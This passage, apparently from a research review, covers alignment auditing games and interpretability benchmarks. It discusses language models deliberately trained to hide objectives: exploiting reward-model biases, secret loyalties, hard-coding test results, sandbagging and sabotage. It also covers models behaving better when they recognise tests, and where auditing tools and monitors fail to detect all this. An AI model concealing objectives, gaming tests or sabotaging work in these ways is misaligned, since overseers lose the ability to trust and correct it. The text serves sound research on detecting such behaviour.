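A failure is more informative if another method solves the same case with the same information, since this shows the case is solvable. For the secret trojans, that would mean giving the clean classifier either to every entrant or to none.

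Evaluators could also hold out a training method, much as the SaTML organisers held out triggers. They might publish models made with five methods for development, then score each tool on models given the same kinds of quirk by a sixth. If a tool's accuracy fell sharply on the sixth while a simpler tool's held steady, the first tool had probably learned to detect the training methods. Szablewski and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could try this now with the seven methods and the students.

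## What is lost when the same planted-objective models are audited again?

In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to have a hidden behaviour, and other teams try to discover it. The test is fair only while those teams don't know what the behaviour is. Publishing the answer lets other researchers learn from the game, but nobody who has read the paper can then play it fairly.

### The 2025 auditing game

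The AI company Anthropic ran the first large auditing game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The planted objective was to exploit mistakes in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The organisers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and trained a language model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases but held back five. The model should exploit those five too if it had learned the general objective, but not if it had only learned a list of habits.

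Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. One audit used a sparse autoencoder. The organisers also tested unusual ways of prompting the model. Something about the biases was revealed in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person passage about "the assistant". The higher rate is useful in practice because 20 independent samples would include at least one revealing passage about 91% of the time.

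However, three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The teams also differed in skill, so the result can't show how much each tool contributed. Repeating the game with the same people wouldn't help, because they now know the answer.

### Agents forget the answer, but their developers don't

Software agents seem to solve this problem, since each run can start with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigates the 2025 model using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and combining the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to success.

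But Anthropic acknowledges that it used the same game to develop and test the agent, though it took measures against overfitting. If developers read a failed run and then tell the agent to keep more hypotheses open, their knowledge of the right hypothesis can influence the new instructions. The 13% success rate may therefore be too high for an unfamiliar model. More runs would measure the success rate on this model more precisely, but they would not show how often the agent succeeds on other models.

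Investigator models may also have read about the game during training. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) guards against a similar problem by giving its auditor a codebase that isn't extremely widely used, so the auditor can't easily recall it. Nobody seems to have tested whether current models remember the 2025 objective. A simple check would be to describe the game to an investigator model without access to the target and ask it to guess the objective.

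### The open replica

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The replica also exploited the five held-back biases, so it had learned more than a list of habits. But it isn't an exact copy of the original test, because the two unusual prompting methods, which had worked on some samples from the original model, almost never worked on the replica.

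Sheshadri and colleagues' search for useful SAE latents shows how knowing the planted objective can help. They ran the replica on the prompts from their own training data and examined the 20 latents most active at the start of its answers. One fired when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. In the original Llama, the same latent fired mainly on technical text, including chemistry terms. They already knew which phrases were planted, so they could see what these cases had in common. They say they don't know whether the latent would have helped a team that was still looking for the objective.

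Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, used the replica as a benchmark. They added a small set of weights, switched on only after the model has answered, and trained them to review the answer honestly. The best version correctly classified 96% of answers in a set that was half biased and half clean. The paper contrasts this with a baseline of nearly 0%, but the two figures measure different things. The replica never admits to a bias, so it misses every biased answer but correctly passes every clean one, which gives it an overall accuracy of 50%.

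An unmodified Llama 3.3 is a more useful baseline. It had no information about the invented biases, yet it flagged 46.1% of the biased answers and only 1.7% of the clean ones, so the biases were easier to notice without that information than the paper suggests. The trained reviewer flagged 96.6% of the biased answers, and some of its reviews named the exact bias. This is good evidence that it drew on what the replica had learned. But unlike the unmodified model, it had also been trained to review answers. Giving both models the same review training would show how much of the difference comes from access to what the replica had learned.

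### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the single target with 56 models. They used four training recipes to plant each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. Two recipes use 40,000 documents that describe the behaviour. The other two use 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate it. All four include a later stage that makes the model less likely to confess, and this stage is stronger in one recipe of each pair.

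An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools. It always has ordinary chat access and usually one extra tool. At the end of each run, it makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model counts the run as a success if any of them is right. The table gives some of the success rates across all the models.

| Tools | Success rate |
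|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat with honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Text completion makes the model continue raw text, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling makes it start its answer with chosen words. In the assisted versions, another language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results. Without this help, the same tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, slightly below chat alone.

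Tools that read or change activations did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker later stage, but lowered it on models with the stronger one. SAEs helped little with any type of model. This seems to contradict the results of the 2025 game, where interpretability tools were key to the agents' success. The results may differ because the SAE in the original audit had been trained on documents describing the biases, while AuditBench used a ready-made SAE for ordinary Llama.

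### Good evidence can still leave an agent guessing

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without an investigating agent. In one test, a language model made ten guesses at the planted behaviour from the tool's output. In another, the model was told the planted behaviour and judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

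The paper gives three explanations. Agents neglect useful tools, and never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Agents also follow false leads, especially when honesty steering makes a model admit to faults it doesn't have. Finally, agents may see a clue without forming the right hypothesis. For example, one target model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE tool reported a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

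Someone who already knows the behaviour would probably spot that clue at once. A researcher who tests a new tool on a published model also knows the behaviour in advance, and is therefore likely to overestimate how much the tool would help a blind auditor.

### Documents and demonstrations

Assisted text completion succeeded on 86.6% of runs with one set of document-trained models and 82.6% with the other. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, and each training recipe contributes 14 models, so it must have averaged about 31% on the demonstration-trained models. The tool's lead therefore comes almost entirely from the document-trained models, which make up half of the benchmark.

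This pattern makes sense because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may repeat their contents when it continues raw text. The tool is then recovering the training material, which is a legitimate way to succeed at the audit but may not work on a model that wasn't trained on documents describing its bad behaviour.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on documents. The demonstration recipes mixed the planted behaviour with an equal number of ordinary conversations, and Sheshadri and colleagues describe no such mixing for the documents. The document recipes also used far more examples. Either difference could have made the models trained on documents easier to audit.

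### How many independent tests are there?

Among the 56 models, four share each behaviour and 14 share each recipe, so they are not 56 independent tests. A tool that is good at finding flattery may succeed on all four flattering models for the same reason.

Suppose a fraction *b* of the variance in a tool's results comes from differences between behaviours, a fraction *r* from differences between recipes, and the remaining fraction *e* from differences peculiar to each model. The average over the benchmark is then as precise as an average over this many independent models:

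$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{b/14 + r/4 + e/56}$$

| Behaviour (*b*) | Recipe (*r*) | Individual model (*e*) | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 56 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 22 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 14 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 9 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 4 |

In the published results, assisted text completion succeeds in about 85% of runs on document-trained models and 31% on the others, so training recipes account for at least 29% of the variance between runs. Its overall average is therefore no more informative than an average over about 12 independent models. The 16 runs per model don't raise this limit, because they repeat the same behaviour and recipe.

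This calculation treats the four recipes as a sample of the many ways a model could acquire a hidden behaviour. If the claim is only about these four recipes, *r* drops out of the calculation and the number of behaviours is the main limit.

Suppose one tool's advantage over another has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across models. The standard error of its average advantage would be 4 points with 56 independent models, but about 10 points with the equivalent of nine. Assisted text completion's 22.5-point lead over chat would probably hold, but its 6.4-point lead over assisted prefilling would not be reliable.

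These studies also mainly use one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues released versions based on Qwen 3 14B, but their main results use only Llama. The open replica of the 2025 game uses the same Llama model, as do the planted models in *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a post about finding models that deliberately underperform. Agreement between these studies is therefore weak evidence about other base models.

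### Detecting the fine-tuning instead of the objective

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also measured how much an auditor could learn from the traces that fine-tuning leaves. When the study translated the average activation differences into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

An agent built on GPT-5 received these words, along with text samples from models steered with the differences, and could ask the models five questions. Another language model graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5, where a 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject. The table shows the share of the 33 fine-tuned models on which each agent's average grade reached a given level.

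| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent could usually identify the subject without asking the model anything, but it was much less often able to find most of the details. Suppose one model is trained on documents about an assistant that secretly favours Russia, and another on documents about an assistant that discusses Russia fairly. The activation differences might produce "Russia" and "Kremlin" for both. A lenient grader could then credit the tool with finding the first model's secret loyalty, even though the tool's output doesn't distinguish the two models.

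The traces may be a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its training loss by shifting its activations towards cakes on every input. To test this, the study replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. This made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, the latter as expected from overfitting. The result for the third was unclear because replacing other parts of its activations was also disruptive.

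Broad chat training left little or no readable trace, so a tool that relies on these traces could miss an objective that developed during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unusually easy to audit for this reason.

The most promising correction is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one web text for every ten training documents reduced the traces significantly, and with equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in the smallest Llama model, where the one-to-ten ratio was enough to bring the traces down to the baseline. Using fewer training documents weakened the beliefs similarly, and removing chosen concepts from the activations during fine-tuning had little effect on the traces. Mixing also did not reliably hinder the activation oracles that Szablewski and colleagues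 tested.

### Control models need fine-tuning too

The simplest control is to run the same agent on an unmodified model. AuditBench allows ten guesses, and some behaviours, such as flattery, are common in ordinary language models. If the agent names flattery in 90% of runs on the flattering model and in 60% of runs on unmodified Llama, most of its apparent success doesn't depend on the planted behaviour. Subtracting the unmodified model's rate would give a fairer score.

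But comparing a planted-objective model with an unmodified one can't show whether a tool has detected the objective or only the fine-tuning. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two harmless fine-tuned models as controls. A human auditor, helped by an automated agent, correctly classified all five within two hours. Random labelling would get all five right once in 32 attempts.

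The harmless fine-tuned models were essential as controls. They behaved worse overall than the production version of Claude, so if production models had been the only controls, average misbehaviour scores alone would have exposed all three sabotaging models. Compared with the fine-tuned controls, these scores clearly identified only one. The auditor caught the other two by reading individual transcripts.

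The two harmless control models would have matched the saboteurs even more closely if they had been trained on the same coding conversations, with normal answers in place of the sabotage. This difference matters little here because the auditor found actual examples of sabotage, but a tool that only compares activations could succeed just by detecting the coding data.

A control can also be too similar to the planted model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* says that some of its deliberately underperforming models probably weren't different enough from harmless models that just needed better prompting. When an auditor confuses two such models, the labels may be wrong.

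### Fresh behaviours and better splits

AuditBench's list of 14 behaviours is now public, which makes its scoring rule easy to exploit. An agent with the list could pick ten behaviours at random and be right 71% of the time without examining the model, which would beat the best tool in the original study. This can't have improved the published results, because the agent ran before the list came out, but an investigator model trained later might have seen it in training.

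The most direct remedy is to plant new behaviours for each study and keep the answers secret until every team has submitted its guesses. AuditBench's training pipeline is public, so other researchers don't have to build one from scratch. Limiting each team to one guess would also help, since a random pick from a known list of 14 behaviours would be right only 7% of the time.

Old models remain useful for development, provided researchers separate them properly from the test models. Sheshadri and colleagues used six behaviours and two recipes to develop their tools, which divides the 56 models as follows:

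| | Recipes used in development | Other recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours used in development | 12 models | 12 models |
| Other behaviours | 16 models | 16 models |

Reporting the four groups separately would show where a tool stops working. A lower score on new behaviours would suggest that the developers had fitted the tool to particular secrets, while a lower score on new recipes would suggest that it depends on how the secrets were planted. The other recipes also produce harder targets, so the comparison should include the chat-only agent, which nobody tuned for a particular tool. The paper gives results for every model, so anyone can calculate the scores for each group.

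The split affects one of the paper's main examples. With SAEs, the agent detected a model's opposition to AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one, but that model is one of the 12 that the researchers used to set the SAE tool's filter. Assisted user sampling has a cleaner success with models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. That behaviour wasn't in the development set, and the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a demonstration-trained one.

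The development set included both document-trained and demonstration-trained models, so a stricter split would hold out one method of planting. Developers could tune their tools on document-trained models with seven of the behaviours, then test them on demonstration-trained models with the other seven. The published results suggest that assisted text completion would do badly on this test, even if nobody had overfitted it to particular models.

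## Do leaderboards help or harm interpretability research?

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks methods by their scores on a shared test. Private test data and planted answers can make those scores more accurate, but a ranking also changes what people work on. Mueller and colleagues wanted this effect when they set up MIB's leaderboards to encourage progress and to show people who use interpretability tools which methods currently work best. They also describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". If that claim is wrong, a successful leaderboard will lead more people to work on the wrong problems.

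### The case for shared tests

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho describes an approach that combines shared data, shared code, and a challenge with an agreed metric and a leaderboard. He argues that it can work for more than prediction. In optimisation, for example, researchers would share standard problems and reference programs, then rank new methods by speed or accuracy.

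This is encouraging for interpretability, which isn't mainly about prediction either. MIB and SAEBench already provide the data and code. But interpretability researchers still disagree about the metric, whereas in optimisation anyone can check which of two solutions is better.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends a similar arrangement where possible, with secret test data and impartial third parties who build the dataset and do the scoring. It also warns that communities that do this can end up focusing only on optimising the score. MIB has secret data, but some of its organisers also co-wrote a competition entry, so they aren't entirely third parties.

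In an interview with Filan (2023) about measuring research progress, Casper complained that engineers working on real safety problems seldom use interpretability tools. He helped develop a benchmark for finding trojans, a job that an engineer might need to do, so a tool that produces striking pictures gets no credit unless they help someone find the trigger. The company Martian makes a similar complaint and offers a $1 million prize for progress, including strong benchmarks. It focuses on code generation because code is easy to test. A prize of that size would increase the temptation to exploit any benchmark used to choose the winner.

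Building a shared test can also expose confusion about what researchers are measuring. Mueller and colleagues found that earlier papers used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some researchers wanted circuits that help a model do a task, while others wanted circuits that reproduce its behaviour, including its mistakes. Some searched for one kind of circuit but scored their results by the standard for the other. MIB measures the two goals separately, with scores called CPR and CMD, and this distinction is useful even to researchers who ignore the leaderboard.

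### What public comparison has revealed

Comparisons with simple methods have changed opinions about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that their 2024 SAE designs reconstructed activations more accurately at a given sparsity, but they couldn't say what the lower error meant for anyone using the SAEs. They learned more from practical tests, such as whether SAE probes coped better with unfamiliar data (they mostly didn't). Without such tests, they think they would have struggled to conclude confidently that SAEs deserved less investment.

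This is good evidence for comparing methods on useful tasks, but weaker evidence for ranking them. The studies that changed the team's mind were separate experiments with strong baselines that didn't require a leaderboard. A leaderboard that only compared SAEs with each other would still have ranked one first, even if they all lost to the baselines. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks, which they kept to cover a wider range of abilities, but their main results compare SAE designs with each other.

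### What a single number hides

SAEBench has no overall score. Its metrics differ in scale and noise, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that any weighting of them would be arbitrary, because one user may care about reconstruction and another about interpretability.

Even a simple average depends on how the organisers scale each metric. Suppose SAE A scores 0.75 on sparse probing and 0.40 on SCR, while SAE B scores 0.77 and 0.35. A has the higher average, 0.575 against 0.560. Suppose also that probing scores for all published SAEs lie between 0.72 and 0.78, and SCR scores between 0.10 and 0.45. If the organisers rescale each metric so that the worst SAE gets 0 and the best gets 1, A averages 0.68 and B averages 0.77. The order reverses because rescaling makes a small difference in probing count for more.

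Averaging a single metric over tasks can also mislead. Mueller and colleagues report that EAP-IG-inputs has the best average CMD, where lower is better. It averages 0.068 over MIB's 11 combinations of task and language model, compared with 0.075 for edge attribution patching, the simpler method it refines. But this lead comes entirely from name completion in Qwen. Without that combination, the simpler method is slightly ahead, at 0.068 against 0.073. EAP-IG-inputs has the higher CPR on all 11 combinations, so it is still the better choice for finding circuits that do the task well, but there is much less reason to prefer it for finding circuits that behave like the model.

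People can still make an overall score when a benchmark declines to publish one. A heading in SAEBench's online summary gives Matryoshka's wins as "5 out of 8 metrics". That count is also a single number, and it gives every metric the same weight and leaves out the size of each win.

### Work that can't enter

A leaderboard can only rank results that its software accepts. For two-digit addition, MIB assumes that the model carries the one. None of the baselines located the carry well on average, possibly because the models don't add this way. A researcher who discovered how they do add would have made an important finding, but couldn't submit it as a better result on this task. Another team could move up the table by finding a more flexible way to fit a carry, even if the model doesn't use one.

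Mueller and colleagues warn that a model's concepts may not match those people use for the same task, and that repeatedly studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions". They therefore chose two tasks that researchers had studied extensively (name completion and arithmetic) and two that researchers hadn't (the multiple-choice questions and ARC).

Leaderboards can also discourage stricter tests. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends trying to understand networks completely. One strict test he proposes is to explain when each feature fires, replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanations, and check that the model works as well as before. According to Gao, every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He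 adds that a result that passes a somewhat stricter test may look no more impressive than earlier work, so people have little reason to write it up.

A leaderboard would probably make this problem worse. A test on which every method scores zero can't rank them, so organisers have good reason to choose tests that separate current methods, but these may be far easier than the tests a correct explanation should pass. Gao proposes that researchers value rigour more. A leaderboard could help by showing scores on the strict test beside those on the easier one, even while every method scores zero on the strict test.

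The wider worry is that a young field will settle on a target too early. One commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post suggests that deep learning did this, pausing the attempt to understand cognition to optimise more legible metrics, but admits that such an explanation is easy to fit to history afterwards. SAE researchers settled on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction before SAEBench existed, so avoiding leaderboards doesn't prevent the problem.

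### Proxy tasks tied to a real goal

Nanda and colleagues propose a middle course. They start with a real goal, which they call a North Star, and choose a proxy task that can measure progress towards it on today's models. They judge the task by whether success on it would convince them that they had made progress towards the goal.

Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple method. The result is useful because it bears on how the model behaves in practice, when it doesn't think anyone is testing it.

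Nanda and colleagues also point out that the direction might itself contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour. They don't think this happened, but they recommend looking for such problems in every proxy task and testing on different data. They warn that a proxy task is "not some benchmark to blindly optimise", and say that a lie detector that only detects a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

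Nanda and colleagues suggest exploring for a limited time, often two weeks, and then looking for a task that shows whether the discovery is real. Lindsey's team relies even less on tasks during a project and uses them mainly as a final check. Choosing the task after the discovery, as Nanda and colleagues allow, is reasonable for open-ended work but weakens the evidence. A researcher who tries five tasks and reports the one that worked has the same selection problem as someone who picks favourable SAEBench metrics. The researcher could use the first success to form a prediction, then test it on a second task chosen in advance.

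### Objections to the middle course

Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the pragmatic approach but thinks it treats Goodhart's law too briefly. The approach advises researchers to attack their own proxy tasks but doesn't tell them how to recognise when a task has stopped tracking the goal. Amer considers this the approach's central open problem.

Researchers could partly address Goodhart effects by keeping a second proxy for the same goal and never tuning on it. If the first score kept rising while the second did not, they would have reason to stop and investigate. Goodhart's evidence came from a similar comparison between targeted and untargeted measures. The check would fail if both proxies had the same flaw, so they should be as different as possible.

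*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (Yogesh, 2026) argues that interpretability has two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a chosen metric. Researchers who study a model's internals have to compete with methods that skip this extra work. Yogesh expects the second scoreboard to crowd out the first. One of his examples is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which train a language model to describe another model's activations in words. The descriptions may be useful, but Anthropic acknowledges that they can include things the activations don't contain.

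Comparing a tool with simpler methods is fair when researchers claim that the tool is practical, since an engineer should use prompting if it works better. The comparison is less fair when the claim is about how a model works, because a simpler method may give the right output without explaining anything. Nanda and colleagues partly address this problem by allowing any falsifiable prediction that follows from an explanation to serve as a proxy task.

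*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard for explanations by calling for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In its example of how a claim can fail, all the doctors in a dataset are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that fires on every doctor might represent "doctor" or "male", and no test on that dataset can tell which. Leaderboards help with falsifiability because the organisers decide in advance what counts as failure. But a high score on one fixed dataset isn't enough for reproducibility in the paper's sense, which requires the explanation to hold on different data too.

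*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) instead turns the task into a training objective. In its example, one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a second network sees only that list and answers questions about the model's behaviour. This approach could use far more data than researchers can by hand. It also optimizes the score harder than any leaderboard does, since training adjusts every weight to improve it. The two networks might learn to use a concept as a code that carries information that its label doesn't convey to a human reader. The post suggests also rewarding the system for how well a person performs using its answers, which would help if the reward came from real people and not only from a language model imitating them.

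### How much researchers use the benchmarks

The clearest figures on MIB come from the BlackboxNLP competition, which attracted four teams with ten methods. Arad and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small number, and they left the leaderboard open afterwards. Three teams entered the circuit track, one with results for nine of the 11 combinations of task and model, and the other two with results for three each. None of their methods has a published score on the small model, which is the only one in the track with a known circuit. These results therefore show that the methods can improve MIB's scores, but not that they are better at finding true circuits.

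Researchers have used SAEBench for a wider range of purposes, including studies of whitening, pruning and SAE ensembles. A team can run it privately on its own computer and use whichever parts it needs, which probably explains some of its popularity. This also explains why later papers differ so much in which of its metrics they report.

SAEBench has improved in response to criticism. After Heap and colleagues questioned interpretability scores by training SAEs on random models, Karvonen and colleagues tested such SAEs for the March 2025 version. SAEs trained on real models generally did significantly better, except on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues also added RAVEL. The results browser keeps the December 2024 scores as a separate release, so readers can trace the finding about ReLU SAEs that later reversed. But researchers can be slow to change, and some papers still used SCR and TPP after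 Chanin's audit.

### Tables, browsers and competitions

The way organisers publish scores affects how people can misuse them.

| Format | Example | What it encourages | Main way to abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked table | MIB's leaderboard | Beating the current best score | Submitting many versions and keeping the best |
| Unranked browser | SAEBench's results website | Examining trade-offs | Quoting only favourable metrics or settings |
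| Timed competition | BlackboxNLP 2025 | Finishing a method by a deadline | Entering several variants and promoting the best |

A ranked table is the easiest format to read, but it can make a tiny difference look important. Organisers could give methods the same rank when the difference between them is within the noise, and exclude methods that haven't been run on every task from any overall ranking. They should also count private attempts, because some companies privately tested many model variants on Chatbot Arena and could publish only the best score.

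SAEBench's browser lets users compare more than 200 SAEs by sparsity, width, design and training time. This helps people choose an SAE for a particular job, but authors can still quote only their best results. Journals and conferences could require authors to attach the full set of scores, which would take little effort because one script runs all the evaluations.

A deadline limits how long teams can tune against the test. It also favours quick improvements, such as averaging existing methods, which worked well in the BlackboxNLP competition. The organisers report the top method from each submission in their circuit results, so a team that enters several equally good methods gets credit for the luckiest score. Asking each team to name its main entry before scoring would prevent this.

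A competition could also accept exploratory work by letting teams submit a written claim about a model and a prediction that follows from it, instead of a circuit or a featurizer. For example, a team that thinks Llama adds without carrying could predict how its answers will change when the organisers edit a particular part of its activations. The organisers would then test the prediction on new sums. They would need to compare it with a simple baseline's prediction, so that teams couldn't succeed by predicting something obvious. Checking each claim would take more work than running a script, so this would suit an annual competition better than a leaderboard that is always open.
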